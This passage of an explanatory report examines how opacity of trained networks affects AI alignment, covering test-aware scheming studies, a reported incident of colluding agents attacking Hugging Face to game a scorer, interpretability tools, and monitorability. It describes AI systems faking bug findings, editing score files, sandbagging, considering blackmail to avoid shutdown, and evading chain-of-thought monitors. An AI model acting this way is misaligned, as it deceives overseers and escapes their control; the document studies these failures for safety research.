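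The formula describes Bayesian inference, which considers all possible settings of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment on small transformers in which gradient descent behaved similarly, approaching a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. In that experiment, however, the simpler solution generalised and the complex one memorised, so the preference for simplicity helped.

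The bias towards simplicity rules out the version of the counting argument that treats all goals that fit the examples as equally likely, but it doesn't settle which goal is simplest. Opacity matters because it stops the makers from checking which goal the AI learned. It doesn't cause the uncertainty about the goal, since a readable AI that learned from the same examples could also learn the wrong one.

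Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI has a definite goal to look for. They imagine a hospital program in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Anyone reading the code would see that its explicit objective is to avoid lawsuits. But if the program considered vastly more plans, they expect it would pick odd ones that the classifier wrongly rates as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than clever schemes to prevent lawsuits. On their view, an AI's "goal" is only a summary of patterns in its behaviour. If so, unreadable weights hide less than MIRI supposes, and a readable objective would also have been less useful, but someone would still have to find out how the AI behaves in untested situations.

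### What a thousand clean tests establish

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt argued about this in a 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published. Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees. Yudkowsky said he trusted them to hold exactly as stated. If 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel all go well, he would accept that the next has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

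That is a fair best guess. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance that the next draw fails would be 1 in 1,002. A cautious engineer would want an upper limit instead. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, and setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

After 1,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. Lowering that limit tenfold requires ten times as many trials without a failure.

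All of this requires the situations an AI meets in use to come from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of those situations are of a kind the tests never included, and the AI fails in half of that 1 per cent. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, which is above the limit, and a billion more tests of the old kind would not reveal the problem.

Yudkowsky expected the most important change to come when an AI became much more capable. In his 2013 version of the smiley-face example, the AI can at first make people smile only by making them happy, so it does this 10,000 times in a row. Once it can produce smiles directly, it stops making people happy. Its goal has not changed, but the programmers could judge it only by its past behaviour.

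He connected this to opacity. The less programmers can see of a system's internals, the more they depend on an "outside view" of it, and the more ways it has to break without warning. By contrast, someone who has read a thermostat's program knows the heating will come on at minus 40, even if nobody has tested it at that temperature.

Steinhardt's better objection was that the world changes all the time. An AI that could cope only with the exact conditions of its tests would fail long before it became a superintelligence, so any AI that became one must already be robust to a good deal of change. Yudkowsky agreed that handling ordinary changes was deeply similar to handling the changes at the end, and said this was the only reason for hope. But he expected many things to change together at the end, including some that had never varied before. Neither of them could settle how far robustness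 to ordinary changes would carry over to that situation, and experiments on current models can't either.

Testing may still be enough in practice. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the view that trial and error will keep working, since machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no theory of why networks generalise. They reply that tinkerers built steam engines successfully until higher pressures and temperatures caused fatal accidents, and engineers then needed thermodynamics to make the engines safe. The comparison supports their call for theory, but it also slightly supports relying on trial and error, because engineers had time to learn from the accidents. MIRI, however, fears an AI accident that leaves nobody to learn from it.

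### Models that recognise tests

A test is even less informative if the AI can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers measured *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found covert actions in models from several companies, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

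They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting. They tested whether the training carried over to new situations using 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, which different researchers had built independently of the training material. Covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction.

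But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed the thought of being in a test from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests. In the most extreme case, better recognition of tests could explain the entire fall in o3's covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent. This would happen if o3 recognised no tests before training and 97 per cent of them afterwards, always behaved well when it recognised one, and otherwise acted covertly 13 per cent of the time both before and after training. A smaller rise in recognition would explain a smaller part of the fall.

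A separate OpenAI evaluation used conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, including ones in which a model might claim to have finished work it had not done. The same training cut deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent in this evaluation. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods and says it does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller, but it names models' awareness of being tested as one possible reason.

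Models also became more aware of being tested during ordinary reinforcement learning unrelated to deception, so developers cannot prevent this just by leaving out deception-related training. Apollo Research's list of findings, *Scheming research*, reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong evaluation awareness and deliberately underperformed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that models' ability to notice tests was improving faster than researchers' ability to test them.

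Software can behave differently in tests even when its code is readable, but opacity makes this harder to detect. A programmer could write a thermostat program that keeps a room at 20 degrees only while an inspector is present, and anyone who read the code would find the line responsible. With trained networks, a model that has stopped deceiving people and one that deceives them only when nobody is checking can produce identical test results. OpenAI says that telling them apart probably requires tools that show a model's motives as well as its outputs. This is the strongest argument that opacity makes alignment harder, because the inability to read the network is exactly what prevents its makers from knowing whether good test results mean they have succeeded.

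The study also shows that the makers had some insight into the model, since they discovered the effect of test awareness by reading and editing its written reasoning. OpenAI considers this source of information fragile and says the field is unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning nobody can read.

### Finding out why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) tries to establish why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

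OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. It had also accidentally given many of them unsolvable tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept their cheating, rather than to steal the answers. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. This fits Yudkowsky's point from 2013 that an AI can understand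 what people want without pursuing it.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand transcripts that included the agents' raw written reasoning. Even so, the automatic classifier they used to sort the messages was so unreliable at separating two kinds of cheating that they merged the categories. In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that a search for attempts to deceive people, rather than the scorer, found that the agents only rarely seemed to have this motive.

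Much of what went wrong had little to do with unreadable weights. Better isolation would have kept even a malicious program away from Hugging Face, and correct tasks would have removed much of the reason to cheat. Training probably mattered too. Most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators describe as highly persistent, and only about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident is also evidence against the view that a network's motives are completely hidden, because the agents wrote many of their reasons in English. They showed little interest in disguising that reasoning, which makes it more believable.

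Researchers cannot tell from the transcripts why training produced agents that would go along with an attack they recognised as wrong. Training may have rewarded persistence too strongly, rewarded cheating that nobody noticed, or taught the agents to value one another's success. Each explanation suggests a different repair. In a readable design, an engineer might find the responsible rule, change it and check the change by reading it. With a trained network, the engineer has to adjust the training and then test the result, so they can't be confident in the repair unless they are confident in the tests.

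According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators with that access could change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour stops. This can identify a cause even if nobody can read the weights.

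## How much of a trained network can be read

As of late 2026, researchers can partly understand some parts of a trained network, but most of what goes on inside one is still inscrutable. They can detect many concepts they already have in mind, follow some short chains of reasoning, and sometimes tell that a model has recognised a test before it writes anything. They cannot list everything a model represents or show that it has no hidden objective. Networks trained to be sparse are easier to read, but companies don't build their main models that way, so most of the research concerns ordinary networks.

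### Why one neuron serves many concepts

A single neuron helps to represent many unrelated concepts, so trying to read a network by finding out what each neuron responds to usually fails. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of values across many neurons.

Suppose a network has only two internal values, and has to represent cats, bridges and taxes. It could use these pairs:

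cats = (1, 0)

bridges = (−0.5, 0.87)

taxes = (−0.5, −0.87)

The pairs, drawn as arrows, point in three directions 120 degrees apart. A reader who sees only that the first value is −0.5 can't tell whether the text is about bridges or taxes. To measure how much of a concept is present, the reader has to multiply the network's values by that concept's pair, entry by entry, and add the results. A text about cats scores 1 for cats and −0.5 for each of the others, and the network can ignore negative scores. The scores become inaccurate only when concepts occur together. A text about both cats and bridges produces (0.5, 0.87), which scores about 0.5 for each instead of 1.

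This interference does little harm if most concepts are absent from most texts, and it shrinks as networks grow. With 10,000 internal values, two directions picked at random typically overlap by about 0.01, so a network can represent far more than 10,000 concepts with little interference between them. Anyone who knew the directions could read off the concepts with simple arithmetic, but training doesn't provide a list of the directions.

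### Looking for one concept

Researchers who know which concept they want can find a direction for it from examples. They collect texts with and without the concept, record the network's internal values h on each, and fit a *linear probe*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each internal value by its own fitted number and adding the results, b is one more fitted number, and p is the probability that the concept is present. Fitting these numbers doesn't change the network. When w·h + b is 0, p is 0.5, and when it is 2, p is about 0.88.

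In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. Each probe was a single weighted sum of the internal values of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They fitted the probes on about 4,000 examples and tested them on different datasets. Some of the harmful requests were disguised with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts were made to look harmful, for instance by asking the model only to repeat an alarming request in capital letters. To the researchers' surprise, the probes were almost perfect, even though a user's intention is fairly abstract.

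However, a probe detects only the concept its makers chose, and they need labelled examples of it. It also shows only that the network contains the information, not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could find the season in a model's internal values while the model answers a tax law question that doesn't depend on it.

### Listing all the concepts

A *sparse autoencoder* is meant to find the directions without being told what to look for. It is a second network that converts the first network's internal values h into a long list of features f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

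f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Gradient descent adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real values and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows as features become more active, and λ sets how much it counts. (This is the classic form, and newer versions enforce sparsity in other ways.)

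The two-value network shows why the penalty is there. One unit of cats rebuilds (1, 0) exactly, but because the three directions add up to zero, so do two units of cats plus one each of bridges and taxes. Both answers have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training leads to the sensible first answer. The penalty also distorts that answer slightly. With λ at 0.2, the loss is lowest at 0.9 units of cats, where an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18 add up to 0.19, compared with 0.2 for one full unit.

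After training, researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to name the feature. Many features have recognisable subjects. This approach was the most popular in the field for a few years.

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether the features were useful for anything that simpler methods couldn't do. On the harmful-prompt test, a probe on a single sparse autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on the new datasets. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage, because a probe that used only a few real concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental details of the training examples, and so should work better on new jailbreaks.

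Ordinary probes also did worse on the values the autoencoder rebuilt than on the originals, so the autoencoder had lost some of the relevant information. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. Smith and colleagues could not rule this out, but they decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods matched sparse autoencoders at several tasks for which the autoencoders had looked promising. In a post about the work, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers admit that good early results repeatedly misled them until they tried harder to find a strong alternative. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data whose true features the experimenters knew. Three of the four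 found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, though their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the features an autoencoder finds are the real ones.

Sparse autoencoders are still useful. Smith and colleagues learned from them that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before running their comparison. Autoencoders can also suggest ideas to check by other methods. But a safety inspector would most want a complete list of the network's concepts, and the evidence that current autoencoders supply one is weak. Probes work better, but they require examples of what they are meant to find, and nobody has examples of an objective they don't suspect the network has.

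### Tracing a two-step answer

Even a perfect list of concepts would not show how a network gets from a question to an answer. For example, a model might complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". It may have worked out that the animal is a spider and then recalled how many legs spiders have, or it may have learned a direct association between webs and the number 8.

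A method that Anthropic published in March 2025 can help to distinguish the two. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a more readable *replacement model* to imitate the main processing blocks of the original network. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works with features, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers run the prompt and record the active features. They then hold fixed the network's choices about which earlier words to draw on, which reduces the direct effect of one feature on another to a multiplication:

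effect = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "webs" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "spider" feature, while an "animal" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.2. Multiplying each activity by its connection gives contributions of 2 and 0.6. If the total input to "spider" is 3, the other 0.4 comes from elsewhere, perhaps from an *error node*, which represents what the replacement model failed to reproduce. Repeating this for every pair gives an *attribution graph*. If its strongest path runs from "webs" to "spider" to "8", the model probably used two steps, first reaching "spider" and then "8".

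The graph is still only a hypothesis, because it describes an imitation. Researchers test it by *steering*, which means adding a direction v to the original network's internal values as it runs:

new h = h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. If weakening "spider" doesn't affect the answer, the graph was wrong or the network had another way to produce the answer.

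Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the research, reports that the largest replacement model picks the same most likely next word as the original on 50 per cent of prompts. Error nodes make up the difference in each graph, but nobody knows what they contain. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The software developer Simon Willison's blog post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* highlights the finding that Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. But a quarter is a low success rate for an inspector who can't choose which behaviour matters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also says that the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

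### What a model is ready to say

The spider prompt comes from a later Anthropic study that used a cheaper tool. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it was about to. To do this, they calculated how a small change in the internal values at one layer would alter the final layer's values, at the same word and at later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix J for each layer:

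word scores = W × J × h

W is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final values into a score for each possible word (the full formula also rescales the values). The highest-scoring words are the ones that h would tend to make the model say, now or later, in an average context. The method averages across contexts because a change might favour a word in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt. The researchers call the tool the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in inputs affect outputs.

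On the spider prompt, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the model's internal values. If those values contained 5 units of the "spider" direction and 1 of the "ant" direction, the swap would make them 1 and 5 and change nothing else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

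The "spider" direction might include some "8", in which case the swap would have inserted the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to get the number. In 50 prompts of this type, swapping the intermediate concept produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Some failures may be due to the lens, which covers only concepts with a one-word name.

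The lens shows only a small part of the network. At any moment about 25 of its words are active, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the internal values. Much of the rest appears to be grammar and bookkeeping rather than reasoning, and the readable part matters far more than its size suggests. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed that part, the model's score on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still write fluently, classify text and answer multiple-choice questions.

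Other computations bypass the readable part. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal values. The model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" in every case, but the model's writing did not depend on that representation. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width, which requires tracking their length, yet no numbers appeared in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues accept that the lens might miss well-practised misbehaviour in the same way. This is a serious gap for safety, because models become more practised at whatever training rewards.

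### Reading models during safety tests

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail. The model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

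The researchers suppressed the directions for a set of words about tests and fiction, and ran the model 30 times on each of six versions of the scenario. Without this change, the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71 per cent of runs, and never attempted blackmail. With the change, it wrote this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 (7 per cent). The outputs of the 180 unaltered runs alone would have suggested a blackmail rate below about 2 per cent. Suppressing these directions is a practical way to address part of the problem of models that recognise tests, but it requires access to the model's internal values. In most of the altered runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons, so recognising the test was not the only thing preventing blackmail.

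The same experiment shows how easy it would be to misread the lens. Words like "leverage" and "threatening" appeared in a model that, without intervention, did not blackmail anybody. They could mean that it was planning blackmail, considering and rejecting it, or noticing that the scenario invited it. The lens lists words but doesn't show how they relate, so an alarm triggered by "leverage" would have flagged a model that was about to refuse.

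The lens was more informative on transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. In one, the model had failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and claim to have found it. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before it had written any word related to deception. In another, the model edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that the scores measured, and the lens showed "manipulation" while it typed the false figures. The model's actions confirmed the lens readings in both cases. Anyone who checked the files would also have found the deception, so the lens gave an earlier warning but didn't reveal anything otherwise undetectable.

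Companies also use these tools for more routine tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's most capable public model, mentions probes that identify refusals, so that refusing to answer biology questions doesn't make a model look less knowledgeable than it is.

### Written reasoning as a second window

Most recent models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. This *chain of thought* is much easier to read than internal values, and investigators learned from it most of what they know about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It can be informative because hard problems take more steps than a model can complete internally before it produces the next word. Gurnee and colleagues' work supports this explanation. When they suppressed the part of the network that the lens can read, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at school mathematics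 problems if it had to answer immediately. The drop was much smaller if it could write out the steps, because the written steps did part of what the internal values normally do.

Written reasoning becomes less informative as models learn to do more without it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much GPT-6 Astra can do without written reasoning by giving it competition mathematics problems with no room for written steps. According to the system card, Astra succeeded half the time on problems that take a skilled person 30.9 minutes, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached that success rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make its figure too high, but the increase is more than eightfold.

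The institute also asked the models to obey a constraint on what they wrote while reasoning. Astra managed this in 93 per cent of samples and Sol in 48 per cent, though control weakened over longer reasoning. Astra's reasoning was generally understandable, but it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute did not test whether Astra does so, and made no claim about how well people can monitor Astra overall.

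OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that in the company's own tests *monitorability*, or how well a reader of a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour, was lower for Astra than for the earlier Sol. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating, and when researchers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. According to the system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline appeared at most output lengths, even when the monitor could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

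OpenAI adds that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to hide something, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra can conceal long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so secret planning may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but the institute's measurement suggests that the range of such tasks is growing quickly. Astra is also harder to evaluate because it reveals less when it misbehaves, so part of its apparent improvement could come from misbehavior being harder to detect. OpenAI says the results show that auditing alignment requires more than reading the chain of thought.

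A change in how companies build networks could make them harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass their internal values through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a word. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until models' reasoning became completely unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning monitorable. How much of a network people can read therefore depends partly on what companies choose to build, and competing companies have a reason to choose the more efficient design.

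### Finding an objective and ruling one out

The best-known test of whether people can find a hidden objective took place at Anthropic in March 2025. Marks and colleagues taught a model that the networks that grade AI answers during training have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or to advice to drink bottled water. They also trained it to write answers that fit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed.

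This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much reading the network helped. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, and a team with the data might have succeeded without the weights. There were also only four teams. If exactly one was going to fail and access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access.

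Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to the same model. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words as the model began to answer ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?", and neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. An older version of the tool, the *logit lens*, which leaves out the matrix J, showed neither word. But the researchers already knew the model's objective. Most of the listed words were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant", and someone who didn't know the objective would have had to notice that "reward" and "bias" were the interesting ones.

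Other researchers had trained a second model in a way that led it to cheat on programming tasks. When it was asked to write a routine function for checking credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words had already appeared earlier in training, after the model had read documents about cheating but before it had received any rewards for programming. The lens may therefore have been detecting what the model had read about as well as what it was disposed to do. On prompts unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of a problem at any stage.

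Finding an objective is easier than showing that there isn't one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds such objectives 80 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds one, the question is settled. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has one falls to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2 per cent

That reduction is useful, but if the audit would find only 20 per cent of such objectives, a clean result lowers the chance only from 10 to about 8 per cent. The size of the reduction depends on the detection rate, which researchers can measure only on objectives that somebody planted. An objective that arose by itself might be harder to find, might have no one-word name, or might be so automatic that it never passes through the part of the network that the tools can read.

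Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for ambitious interpretability research in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He pointed out that developers can discover a jailbreak only by trial and error, but someone who could look inside a model might systematically block all jailbreaks and find out what dangerous knowledge it has. He also argued that opacity keeps AI out of financial and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes could do serious harm. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Researchers have made progress since then, especially on models that recognise when they are being tested. But blocking all jailbreaks requires knowing that none is left, and interpretability tools are weakest at showing that something is absent.

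Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, became much more pessimistic about how reliable interpretability can be. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argued that no current line of research will produce highly reliable ways to check whether a superintelligent system is safe. According to an abstract of the post on Pablo Stafforini's website, interpretability methods make errors, have no known truth to be compared with, and struggle to prove that deception is absent. Nanda thought a sufficiently intelligent system could get round behavioural tests too, and recommended using several imperfect methods together so that one might catch a problem another missed.

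Combining these methods helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If an audit of the internal values and a reader of the written reasoning each miss a fifth of hidden objectives independently, together they miss only one in 25. If both miss the same fifth, using both catches no more than using one. The evidence from Astra is concerning because when a model reasons more internally and writes less down, reading its written reasoning becomes less effective, while the audit of its internal values doesn't improve.

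Nanda has also changed what his own team works on. Introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with him, Wiblin wrote that the most ambitious version of the field, a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, was "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple, boring and effective. By December 2025, his team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). The team now looks for measurable tasks on current models that bear on a specific safety goal, and tries simple methods first. His example was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognised when it was being tested, in which adding a direction to the model's internal values worked better than more complicated techniques.

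## What gradient access does and does not change in a network

*Gradient access* means being able to compute how each weight affects a measured error and to change all the weights accordingly, even without understanding what they do. It lets developers shape a network's behavior on training examples far more precisely than anyone can shape a person's. It gives them less control over the network's behavior in situations that training never covered, and it can't correct a score that rewards the wrong thing.

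### The white-box argument

In September 2023, Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* set out what she called the white box argument, which, as far as she knew, nobody had put in writing before. It starts with the difficulty of raising a child. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections, and nobody can measure more than a tiny fraction of them. Parents have to influence a child from the outside, through examples, rewards and punishments, without being sure that any of these will push behaviour in the direction they want. Children sometimes do the opposite of what they are told just to rebel, yet most people turn out reasonably kind.

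The developers of a network can read and overwrite every weight with almost no effort. They can also compute the gradient for any criterion they can express as a differentiable score. Someone who could only run the network and see its score would have to nudge each weight separately to find its effect. For Llama 3.1 405B, a single training step would take about 405 billion runs. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds all 405 billion effects with roughly the computation of three runs.

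Belrose adds that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because its calculation includes everything the network computes. She expects training to make a secret plan to kill the AI's developers less likely, since gradient descent favours the simplest solution that performs well and such a plan does nothing to improve the AI's answers. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), she and Quintin Pope say that training can also dismantle the circuitry behind such a plan and reuse it for something that improves performance. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

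Belrose and Pope also pointed out that developers can run as many controlled experiments on an AI as they like. Developers can put it in a simulated environment, make a change, see what happens, then reset its memory and try again, whereas psychologists can't make a human subject forget the last experiment. Belrose and Pope expected each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next, even at very high levels of ability.

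MIRI's usual complaint, that nobody understands the weights, does not directly address this argument. By "white box", Pope meant that optimising a system from the inside controls it better than optimising it from the outside, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works. He told critics in the comments on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that the term had almost nothing to do with interpretability. Belrose defended the term as a correction to the habit of calling networks black boxes.

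Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, proposed two facts that everyone could accept instead of arguing further about the label. The first is that it might take decades to find a satisfying explanation for why a language model reliably answers "apple" instead of "banana", whereas the designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain why quickly. The second is that anyone with the model's weights can view them all and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do to a mouse's brain. He thought neither fact alone was enough to make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

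The two sides also make different comparisons. Belrose and Pope compare a network with a brain, while MIRI compares it with an AI whose makers wrote down its goal. A network could easily be simpler to align than a brain but harder to align than an AI with a written goal. The white-box argument therefore doesn't refute the claim that opacity made alignment harder than it would have been with a readable design, but it does give a reason to think the remaining problem is manageable.

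### Responses that training never triggers

Gradient descent takes account of everything inside a network, but only through its effect on the loss. A network with two inputs shows what this leaves out:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose x₁ is the ordinary content of a request and x₂ is a signal that never appears in training, so x₂ is zero in every example. With squared error as the loss, the gradients are

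for w₁: 2 × (output − target) × x₁

for w₂: 2 × (output − target) × x₂

Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in all its training data. The gradient for w₂ is then always zero, however large the error. Let w₁ start at 1 and w₂ at 5, and let the training example have x₁ = 2 and a target of 6. Training moves w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 5. The loss is now zero, and the network passes every test in which x₂ is zero. But when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, it outputs 11 instead of 6.

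Developers often add *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not the weight affects the loss. If η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay, the fraction of w₂ left after n steps is

(1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nηλ)

With ηλ = 0.00001, w₂ falls from 5 to about 1.8 after 100,000 steps, or about 37 per cent of its original size. Shrinking it to 1 per cent would take about 460,000 steps. A short, 1,000-step round of safety training would leave it at 99 per cent.

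Gradient access makes the dormant response easy to remove if developers know about x₂, but they have to train on examples with the signal alongside ordinary ones. If they train only on x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 with a target of 6, gradient descent changes both weights and settles at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 4. The network then gets the new example right but answers 2 instead of 6 when the signal is absent. Training on both examples leads to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0, which removes the dormant response.

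In a real network, different responses share much of their circuitry, so ordinary training can affect a dormant one. Suppose the signal has to pass through the same weight as the ordinary content:

output = w₁ × (x₁ + w₂x₂)

The strength of the dormant response is now w₁ × w₂. As training moves w₁ from 1 to 3, the strength rises from 5 to 15, even though x₂ has never appeared. If w₁ had started at 6, the same training would have cut the strength from 30 to 15. When a dormant response shares weights with other responses, training on those others can therefore make it stronger or weaker.

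Concepts can overlap inside a network, which is called superposition, so x₂ may be slightly above zero even when the signal is absent. If x₂ is 0.01 instead of 1, the gradient on w₂ is a hundredth as large for the same error, and that gradient disappears once the network answers ordinary inputs correctly.

Belrose and Pope's argument works best for a secret plan that makes a network's answers worse during training, or that occupies circuitry that could otherwise improve them. Gradient descent will then tend to weaken the plan. If the plan is dormant, there may be almost no gradient against it. If the plan is to behave well until training ends, the planning may help produce the good answers, so training can strengthen it. Belrose would reply that a network can give good answers more simply without such a plan, which is the simplicity argument she and Pope used against the counting argument.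 That is a stronger reason to think training won't create the plan than to think training will remove one that already exists.

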